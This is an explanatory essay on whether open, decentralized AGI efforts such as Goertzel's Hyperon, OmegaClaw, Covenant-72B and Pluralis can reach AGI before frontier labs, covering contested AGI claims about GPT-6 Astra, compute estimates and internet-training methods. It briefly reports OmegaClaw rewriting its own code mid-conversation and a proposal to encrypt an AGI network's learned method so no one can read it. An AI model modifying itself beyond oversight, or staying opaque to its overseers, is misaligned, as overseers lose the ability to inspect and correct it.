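# Can open-source, decentralized AGI projects reach AGI before the big technology labs?

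## Who is in the race, and what would count as winning?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers haven't agreed on a precise definition or a test. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are trying to build it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI in the early 2000s, argues that open projects outside any single company's control can build it first, and some open-source advocates and start-ups agree. Analysts who judge the race by computing power, above all the research institute Epoch AI, think such projects are unlikely to get enough of it.

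The optimists' case mixes three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a different design for AI could do without giant data centres. The second is that scattered computers, joined over the internet, could train a model as good as the best. The third is that open models trail closed ones by so little that open projects must be able to win. If a company trains a superb open model in a giant data centre, for example, that is no evidence that scattered computers could do the same.

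### Why frontier labs build giant data centres

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the cycle. The chips process a batch of data, adjust the weights slightly so that the model fits that batch a little better, and share the change with one another before starting the next batch. After billions of updates, developers can tune the model into a chatbot.

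Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (the word fragments a model learns from). Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which was a large run for 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the computation used to train frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year from 2010 to 2024, which compounds to at least a thousandfold every five years.

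Besides doing arithmetic, the chips have to update one another several times a second, and a chip sits idle while it waits for a message. So labs pack their chips into one place and join them with very fast, short connections. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do this arithmetic) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* put the site's planned power capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, as much as one of the world's largest aluminium smelters uses.

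### Open weights, open source and decentralization

People use "open" for several different things, and much of the confusion about the race starts there.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and adapt it, and the developer can't take it back. But the weights alone aren't enough to work out how to make another model like it. For this question, an open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Decentralization is separate from openness and concerns who supplies the computers, who pays and who decides.

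Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, owns Kimi K3.1 Pro and has released its weights. Outsiders can do what they like with the model, but Moonshot alone decided how to train it and will decide whether to release the next one. Members of Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, publish their code, data and experiments as they work. Marin's development is therefore more open than Kimi's, but its hardware isn't much more decentralized because its computing power still comes from a central supply.

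In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that anyone could help train over ordinary internet connections, and whose weights they released under the permissive Apache License. However, they expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre equipment far beyond a home computer. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants. Hyperon, Goertzel's framework for AGI, has open code and combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. He means it to run on a decentralized network, so its decentralization is partly a plan.

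A single company can also control a training run spread across distant computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes training over the internet from Microsoft's and Google's plans to link their own gigawatt-scale data centres for one enormous run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes the same distinction between the largest computing companies and communities of volunteers. Both kinds of developer must reduce the traffic between distant chips, so much of the engineering overlaps, even though the politics are entirely different. A technique that lets a crowd train a model together may therefore help Google at least as much as it helps the crowd.

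A few people may control a project even when many parties own the computers. Covenant-72B's participants coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with a digital token, TAO. In April 2026 the company behind the model, Covenant AI, left Bittensor, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant alleged that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, kept effective authority over it and had taken "punitive actions". Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending emissions, the new tokens that fund projects on the network. Steeves replied that he has no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. A public record of who contributed chips couldn't settle this dispute, which was about who holds power over the network.

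### The contenders and their interests

Goertzel works through several linked organizations. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide decentralized infrastructure for AGI. In August 2025, TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI* described him as chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, a wider group with the same aims. The newest organization is OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"). In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel plans for a foundation to hold the open-source code and an irrevocable mission, while a separate company, OpenBGI Labs, runs commercial joint ventures.

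His reasons for openness are partly ethical and partly commercial. He argues that if one faction can capture an AGI system, some faction almost certainly will, and cites OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit beginnings as the example. He also expects governments and regulated industries to hesitate to rely on a system that they can't audit and that a single board could redirect. In spring 2026, the month after Anthropic released its Mythos model, he wrote that human-level AGI could emerge within 12 to 18 months, though it "could easily be 36-48 months instead". In the same post, he concedes that the organization to deploy his technology at the necessary scale does not exist yet, which is a problem if he hopes to be first on such a short timeline.

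Several groups are working on training AI models over the internet. Slides from Hugging Face (2025), the company that hosts much of the world's open AI, sort three of them by method. Prime Intellect gives each participant a copy of the model and a different share of the data. Pluralis Research divides the model itself among participants. Nous Research compresses the messages participants send each other. A single project could combine all three methods. Covenant AI, a fourth group, differs mainly in not requiring participants to be approved. Lidin and colleagues point out that Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and another training run, Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved participants.

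The race also includes funders such as the Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit that makes grants to and investments in people building AGI in the open (Turner, 2026, *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders*). Companies that release weights, such as Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai, are contenders too. They count as "open" because of what they publish, not how they are governed, and they look much more like the frontier labs than like Goertzel's network.

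Almost everyone with a firm opinion about this race has a stake in it. Goertzel uses his post to appeal for investors as well as to make an argument, and he foresees a role for "token economics" across his network. Holders of such tokens benefit if the public believes in decentralized AI; TAO lost 15% when Covenant left, then partly recovered. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* asserts that there is "no core technical blocker" to decentralized training, and the company's own work depends on that being true. The interests on the other side are larger. Frontier labs justify their spending by the belief that scale wins, and Nvidia sells them the chips and owns part of OpenAI. Even Clark, whose newsletter provides a useful outside view of Covenant-72B, co-founded Anthropic.

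### Has somebody already won?

All of this assumes that the race is still under way, but in September 2026 two of the most powerful people in the industry suggested it wasn't.

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "blurry" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He was replying to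 the head of Crusoe, a company that builds data centres. Huang had said much the same in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* That was nearly half a year before Astra came out, so his definition of AGI evidently didn't require Astra.

If the two men are right, a closed lab has won, with a closed model and an enormous cluster of chips in one place. (That still wouldn't prove that AGI needs such a cluster, only that the lab with the cluster arrived first.)

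Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. His standard is much stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a system could meet OpenAI's standard and still fail his.

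The AGI Society, a research body whose board Goertzel chairs, examined the question more systematically in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026). A separate executive team runs the society day to day, according to its *Leadership & Board* page. The paper compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a human, to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would consider success at eight of them strong evidence of generality. The society found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, although The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's own definition.

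The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It accepted Astra's scores as evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly tested the model on others. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain.

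Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on how the test was set up. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which a system must explore, work out the goal and plan its moves without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. How to interpret the higher score therefore depends largely on whether memory outside the model's weights counts as part of its intelligence. Brockman regards the way a system remembers as an implementation detail, and said that letting models write notes to themselves has worked surprisingly well. Goertzel regards the same practice as a hack and wants lasting, structured memory built into the design. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

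The society has a stake in the answer, since its chair's projects can only be first if nobody has reached AGI yet. But its main point doesn't depend on trusting him. Without an agreed test, saying that AGI has arrived is closer to choosing a definition than to reporting a finding. The evidence supports at most the claim that Astra meets some reasonable definitions, and probably not the strictest.

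### Three ways to win

It is very unclear what would count as reaching AGI, so winning could mean at least three different things for an open project.

The most ambitious way to win is for an open project to reach AGI before any closed lab does, which is what Goertzel wants. This is already impossible under Huang's definition of AGI. Under stricter definitions, outsiders may not be able to tell who is first, because labs keep their strongest systems private for a while. An open project that overtook every public model might therefore still be behind. The AGI Society gives the example of OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, disclosed in September 2026. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify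 it.

A more modest result is matching the leaders several months later. That delay would matter little if AGI mostly spreads like ordinary software, but the gap could grow if the first lab can use its system to speed up its own research.

The least demanding definition of winning is keeping available an open system that anyone can run, inspect and change, and that is good enough for serious work even if a better closed system exists. Much of Goertzel's own argument, about buyers who need to audit what they rely on and about the danger of capture, requires only this. Such a system needn't come from a decentralized project. Moonshot or Z.ai could supply it from an ordinary data centre, for as long as the company's managers chose to keep releasing weights.

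## Could a different design reach AGI without giant data centres?

Goertzel wants an open project to reach AGI first. In a June 2026 debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he doesn't aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He is counting on a different design that needs less computing power.

### The argument

His posts from 2026 and the debate add up to an argument with five steps:

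1. Scaled-up language models won't reach AGI by themselves. Predicting the next word might get there with unlimited resources, but nobody has those.
2. AGI needs lasting memory, reasoning whose steps the system can inspect, and continual learning, which means learning while in use. Developers instead train a language model and then freeze its weights, partly because further training tends to overwrite what it already knows.
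3. Hyperon supplies the missing abilities in one framework and keeps language models as a component.
4. Hyperon's parts can run on scattered, ordinary computers or modest server farms.
5. The frontier labs' lead in computing power therefore doesn't decide the race.

There is also an unstated sixth step, which is that the labs won't simply take the better design and run it on more chips.

Many researchers accept some version of the first two steps. But even if those steps are right, AGI might still need giant data centres, because an AI with excellent memory and explicit reasoning could need as many chips as a language model, or more. So the answer depends largely on what Hyperon's parts do and how much computing they need.

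### How Hyperon would work

Hyperon's central component is the Atomspace, a store of knowledge that all the other components work on. The store is a network of linked items called atoms, each of which can stand for a fact, a rule, a goal or a piece of a program. Hyperon's developers write programs in MeTTa, a language they designed so that a system can read and rewrite its own code.

Suppose a user mentioned last month that her friend Ana is vegan, and now asks whether Ana would eat the lasagne at a local restaurant. A language model could translate the question into atoms, and the Atomspace would already hold the earlier conversation. The attention system, Economic Attention Networks, would then give more computing time to the atoms that look relevant, such as "Ana", "vegan" and "cheese", and leave the rest unprocessed.

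Next, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the reasoning engine, would combine the uncertain facts. If 90% of lasagnes contain cheese, and Ana refuses 95% of dishes with cheese and 40% of dishes without it, the chance that she refuses the lasagne is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.9. (This assumes that cheese is the only thing about lasagne that affects her choice.) The system could answer "probably not" and show each step of its reasoning.

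Evolutionary learning would help as the system answered many such questions. Hyperon's component for this, MOSES, generates small programs and tests them, so it might find a better rule for predicting what guests will eat. Neural networks would handle inputs such as photographs of menus, and would ideally keep learning from each conversation.

An ordinary chatbot could answer the lasagne question too. Hyperon's promised advantages are a lasting memory and reasoning that people can check. But a real Atomspace would offer a huge number of possible inferences at every step. With 100 options per step, there are 10²⁰ possible ten-step chains. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel calls choosing the next step "the AGI-scale problem". He proposes that the system do a lot of slow reasoning, record which steps worked and use those patterns to guide the next round. He writes that his team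 has only recently had the infrastructure to experiment with this properly. Hyperon therefore still has to learn its hardest task, which could take a great deal of computing.

The claim about ordinary hardware depends partly on predictive coding, a different way to train neural networks. Developers train today's models with backpropagation, which sends an error signal from the output back through every layer. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer and adjusts its connections to reduce its own error. Each layer needs information only from its neighbours, so there is less need to coordinate the whole network. Goertzel argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that such networks can therefore run on many ordinary computers, and that Hyperon's non-neural parts suit mixed hardware even better.

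This is plausible, but local learning doesn't guarantee less traffic. Neighbouring layers usually exchange several rounds of messages before the network settles, which would be slow if the layers were on different continents. Goertzel told Shapira that academics had explored alternatives to backpropagation but hadn't scaled them up. FabricPC, his team's software for scaling them up, is new.

More importantly, a design that runs on ordinary computers may still need a great many of them. Goertzel said in the same debate that his projects need "a lot more compute", and that even experiments to improve basic learning algorithms probably require machines at large scale. He hopes to use the processors in everyone's phones and laptops as well as server farms. That would change who owns the computers, but the projects might still need an enormous amount of computing.

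### OmegaClaw's borrowed language model

The most developed product of this work is OmegaClaw, an AI agent, which is a program that runs a language model in a loop to plan, use tools and act on the results. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as the first thing to come out of the Hyperon effort. He liked OpenClaw, an existing agent, but thought its code was a mess. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, built a version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and gave it an Atomspace for memory.

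According to Goertzel, OmegaClaw remembers what it did, why, and whom it was talking to. It can also rewrite its own code during a conversation. Early versions sometimes broke themselves this way, so the team now has the agent try changes on a clone first. He told Shapira that, for the first time in his AGI career, a practical system had shown far more capability than he thought he had put in.

But much of that capability comes from the language model, as Goertzel acknowledges. He thinks a breakthrough to human-level AGI would probably require a better one. He plans to start with a pretrained model, which would still have been trained in a data centre, and use predictive coding for the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The weights could then keep changing as the agent works.

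OmegaClaw therefore can't show that AGI is possible without giant data centres. It could support the weaker claim that a small project can add the missing pieces cheaply once a large company has paid for the language model. That approach might reach AGI, but it would leave Goertzel relying on the companies he hopes to beat, at least as long as better language models keep making better agents.

Running the same language model with and without the Hyperon components would show whether they improve its scores. No one seems to have published such a comparison, or a score for Hyperon or OmegaClaw on a benchmark also used to test frontier models. Neither system appears on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts outside submissions. OpenClaw is listed there with a score of 5.2% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

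Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw's strengths don't necessarily show up on benchmarks currently, and that ChatGPT didn't top the benchmarks at first either. That's a fair defence of an early product, but poor evidence that the project will reach AGI first. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, from around August 2026, Goertzel acknowledged that his team didn't yet have a set of tests for measuring progress. He proposed using mazes, robot tasks, software repairs and scientific problems, along with comparisons to show whether each new component had caused an improvement. Groups of OmegaClaw agents would turn research papers into code, add one mechanism at a time and keep whatever helped. He says it's a hypothesis that this process would speed itself up, and lists several ways it could stall. The tests are sensible, but until somebody runs them, it's impossible to tell how much Hyperon adds.

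### Has scaling slowed?

Goertzel's case against the labs' design looks weaker now than when he made it. In spring 2026, he wrote that ten times the training compute now produced roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and that reasoning over long horizons was improving slowly. He gave no source for the ratio, which is also hard to interpret because a model that already scores 60% on a test can't double its score.

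If the ratio is right anyway, extra compute would double performance in about a year and a half, the time the compute used for frontier training takes to grow tenfold at the rate Epoch AI found for 2010 to 2024.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on estimates of how long skilled people need for each task. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about 32-fold in a year and a half.

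Both figures could be true. METR's trend includes every source of improvement, such as better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and better tools around the model, as well as more compute, so it doesn't show that a tenfold increase in compute improves models as much as it used to. Because labs can improve their models in these other ways, Goertzel's ratio could be right without AI progress having slowed. His separate claim that long-horizon reasoning is improving slowly is much harder to defend.

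A model with a long time horizon can't necessarily do every job of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks have been mostly self-contained, with answers a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Goertzel's view that language models are weak at real creativity, though they don't show that Hyperon would do better.

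He also wrote that recent gains weren't the kind of generalization AGI researchers care about. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable test of that kind of generalization because its games are unfamiliar. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Part of the increase may come from a more helpful test set-up, but even Astra's score in the standard set-up was a huge improvement.

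ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes in which Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own algebraic shorthand for planning. That looks a lot like the explicit reasoning Goertzel wants, even though Astra doesn't have Hyperon's logic engine. His point about continual learning still stands, because the games are short and closed-ended, and a model can succeed at them without updating its weights.

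Some evidence suggests that progress at the labs is accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, an open project would have to catch up with a lab whose progress is accelerating.

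### Could the labs take the design?

If Hyperon works, a frontier lab could download its open code and run it on far more chips. Goertzel would keep his lead only if the design gained little from extra computing power, or if the labs were slow to adopt it.

He expects the big labs to be slow to adopt a different design. He thinks their business models depend on the current architecture and reward quick product improvements, while a system like Hyperon becomes useful only when many parts work together. He also thinks the labs neglect creativity because they can automate much of the economy without it. Large companies do sometimes fail to exploit a good design. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, yet OpenAI built ChatGPT on it first. But Google then caught up, helped by its money and data centres.

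Some of Goertzel's own remarks also weaken his case. He told Shapira that leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery". Labs are evidently willing to combine language models with other methods when it improves a product. He also said that under modern capitalism, people put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself in practice, and then put in much more. If so, a convincing demonstration of Hyperon would lead the labs to copy it.

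Results on ARC-AGI-3 are a small example of how quickly this can happen. In July 2026, several outside teams reported scores of 99% or more on its public games. Their agents worked out and tested the rules of each game, and one team spent just $400. By early September, Astra had come close to a perfect score on games that weren't public, in the set-up that preserved its reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the outside teams reported their own scores and Astra played different games. Still, it suggests that a clever design built around a language model can help a lot, but that the advantage may last only a couple of months.

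### Would a network outgrow its copies?

Goertzel also argues that a network gains more from each new participant than a breakaway copy can. New participants add knowledge to the shared store and help the whole system improve. A copy starts with an old snapshot and fewer contributors, so it falls further behind. For example, lessons from reasoning about biology might combine with lessons from finance into general methods that neither group would have found alone.

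He developed this idea mainly to stop malicious groups from copying a powerful AGI, but it would also hinder a frontier lab that tried to copy one. To make copying even harder, he proposes splitting the system's learned method for choosing inferences into encrypted pieces held on many computers. The computers would work together to reveal only the next step, and nobody would hold the whole method.

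Goertzel acknowledges several weaknesses. An attacker could watch the network long enough to train an imitation. A government might have the resources to rebuild much of what makes the network valuable. The largest token holders might gain control of its governance, which he calls an unsolved engineering problem. And early on, the network won't have accumulated enough to protect.

The last of these is the most serious for the question of who reaches AGI first. The advantage comes from being large, but the network would be small during the period when it had to overtake the labs. The labs already have enormous numbers of users and could try to learn from them in a similar way. It's also doubtful that every new participant helps, since some will contribute errors, duplicates or sabotage. Goertzel gives reasons to expect growing returns but no measurements of them.

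The encryption would also conflict with Goertzel's goal of making AGI open and easy to inspect, because even honest contributors couldn't copy or read the most valuable thing the network had learned.

### Forecasts and progress so far

In the spring, Goertzel gave two forecasts for AGI, one for 2027 and a slower one for 2029 or 2030. In the June debate he favoured 2029, but said it might come in 2027 or as late as about 2032. These forecasts overlap, but their combined range is too wide to be much use in judging whether his project is on schedule. In the 2000s he argued in talks that human-level AGI was possible in ten years "if we really, really try". He told Shapira that the world didn't try hard enough until ChatGPT came along, which may be true, but it makes the old forecast hard to test.

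The organizations meant to supply the decentralized infrastructure have had a mixed record. *ASI Alliance Chain Launch* (Noda, 2026) reports that SingularityNET, Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and CUDOS merged into the ASI Alliance in 2024. In November 2025, the alliance launched a developer version of its blockchain, ASI:Chain, and released the first alpha version of Hyperon at the same event. Ocean Protocol had withdrawn the month before and is not among the partners named in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Unveils DevNet For AI-Native Blockchain Applications*.

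ASI:Chain would let Hyperon systems run across many computers without a central owner. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) listed a public test network for 2026 and the full network for late 2026 or early 2027. In his post from around August, Goertzel still described both as future stages, though he said that groups of agents could already run on SingularityNET's older platform. The alliance's token had a market value of $541 million in June, before the full network existed. On Goertzel's fastest timeline, AGI would arrive within about a year of that network's planned launch, which leaves very little time to attract the participants who are supposed to give it an advantage.

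## Can scattered computers train a frontier model over the internet?

Even without a new design, an open project might compete by using computers that other people already own to train the same kind of model as the frontier labs. The groups working on internet training hope to do this. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from Pluralis Research, describes an "enormous pool of compute" held by universities, independent researchers and private individuals, which current methods can't use for training. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman, founder of the cryptocurrency investment firm CoinFund, describes decentralized training as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than either the United States or China.

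Most of the world's AI chips are outside any single data centre. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and that the largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total. To use the rest, a project would have to train well over slow connections and persuade enough owners to take part. The evidence is much more encouraging on slow connections than on persuading owners.

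### How to train over a slow connection

Chips in a data centre normally exchange updates after every batch of data, which would be far too slow over home internet. Epoch AI gives the example of training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, over connections of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would send 32 bits per parameter in each direction and take about eight days. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, so communication alone would take roughly 5,300 years.

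Developers have several ways to shrink this number. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each participating computer or cluster, called a node, trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own data. The nodes then share and combine the total changes in their weights before continuing. The researchers found that nodes could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example, that cuts 5,300 years to about 11.

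Nodes can also send fewer bits. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 brings the total down to about 1.3 years. If they also send only the largest quarter of the changes, it falls to about four months. Each node keeps a tally of what it left out and adds it to later messages, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

The four-month figure is idealized because it leaves out the time the chips spend on arithmetic, the extra bits needed to identify which changes a message contains, and any loss of quality from combining the methods.

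DiLoCo itself measurably reduces performance, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one node to eight hurts performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same damage, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralized run, though that is a long way to extrapolate from eight nodes. A sixfold increase might still be acceptable if the extra computers were cheap enough.

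DiLoCo also requires every node to hold the whole model, which a home computer can't do if the model is large. Pluralis instead divides the model's layers into stages and puts each stage on different machines. Each batch of data passes from one stage to the next, so the machines have to send each other intermediate results. Pluralis designs the model so that these results can be compressed to about a hundredth of their size. Splitting also becomes more practical as models grow, since doubling a model's width roughly doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the arithmetic.

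Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered computers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Different computers can generate the attempts separately, even if their copies of the model's weights are slightly outdated. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from Alibaba's already trained QwQ-32B. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

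Epoch AI concludes that internet training is probably feasible at frontier scale, but its main worked example falls short of that scale. The example starts with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Sending fewer and smaller numbers between computers would allow a model eight times larger. Because larger models also need more training data, training it would take about 64 times as much compute. Communicating while the chips are still working would allow another factor of four, bringing the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI's optimism seems reasonable, but getting the rest of the way would require further methods, many of which nobody has tested at scale or in combination.

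### The largest runs so far

The best evidence that these methods work is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI and outside participants trained over the Bittensor network. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Lidin and colleagues had each participant train for 20 minutes and then exchange updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. They divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. Together, these steps made the updates about 146 times smaller.

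Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). These results show that training over the internet can produce a decent large model, but not how much the slow connections reduced its quality, because Covenant-72B used less compute than Llama 2 and probably had better training data. Llama 2 also came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years before the Covenant paper.

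The run was also small by data-centre standards. At most 20 participants contributed to each round. At eight B200 chips each, that would total 160 chips, although some participants contributed more. Nvidia sells similar chips in racks of 72, so the world's largest training run over the internet used about as many chips as two or three racks.

Pluralis attempted a harder run in May and June 2026, when Avraham and colleagues trained its Pluralis-8B model mostly on consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 outside nodes took part, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Machines holding the same layers kept their weights roughly in sync by averaging a random 5% of them every 20 steps. For the same amount of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized run on H100s, and the model learned almost as well.

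That's an impressive result for such unreliable hardware, but the run was only about a fifteenth the size of Covenant-72B's. Pluralis admitted at most 60 outside nodes at a time and operated 44 of its own, including all the nodes that ran the model's first and last stages. The 60 places filled within two days, so a shortage of volunteers didn't keep the run small. It's unknown whether the system would still work with thousands of nodes.

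No larger joint run seems to have appeared since Covenant-72B. In the most interesting successor, Teutonic-I, participants trained separately. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, they competed in a 70-day contest on Bittensor in summer 2026. Each took the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced the current best only if it was better by a statistically reliable margin. The final model has 8.6 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, yet it scored 75.3% on MMLU. Nobody has independently reproduced that score, and the page doesn't identify the training data or indicate whether anyone checked it for test questions.

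A contest needs very little communication, but it doesn't pool computing power. Challengers won only 203 of the 2,163 duels, so most submissions contributed nothing directly to the final model. Every serious challenger must also be able to train the whole model alone, so in a contest for a frontier model, each would need something like a frontier lab's cluster.

The open project Marin launched a larger run than Covenant-72B, using computing power from a single gift. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on chips donated by the family foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the company that makes them. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

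### Could a network gather enough computers?

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. But their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the faster trend has slowed. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another twentyfold increase would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B was still within the old range. One slow year is weak evidence, because progress comes in occasional large runs and somebody may be preparing one now. Still, internet training would now have to grow even faster in later years to catch up by 2031.

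Frontier training runs have also grown. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra may have used about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times as much as Covenant-72B's. This is a rough guess based on 100,000 of the GPUs OpenAI used for Astra. It assumes that they ran for 100 days at the same speed and efficiency as the chips in Epoch AI's study of a 10-gigawatt training run.

Epoch AI looked at two older networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin, to see how large a decentralized training network might become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network that powerful could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's participants own about $30 billion of equipment. Their machines can't train AI models, but the same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centres, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

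| Training run or network | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, over the internet | 3 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B, over the internet | 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, on donated chips | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 days on a network as powerful as Folding@home | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra, rough estimate | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| A run on AI hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ |

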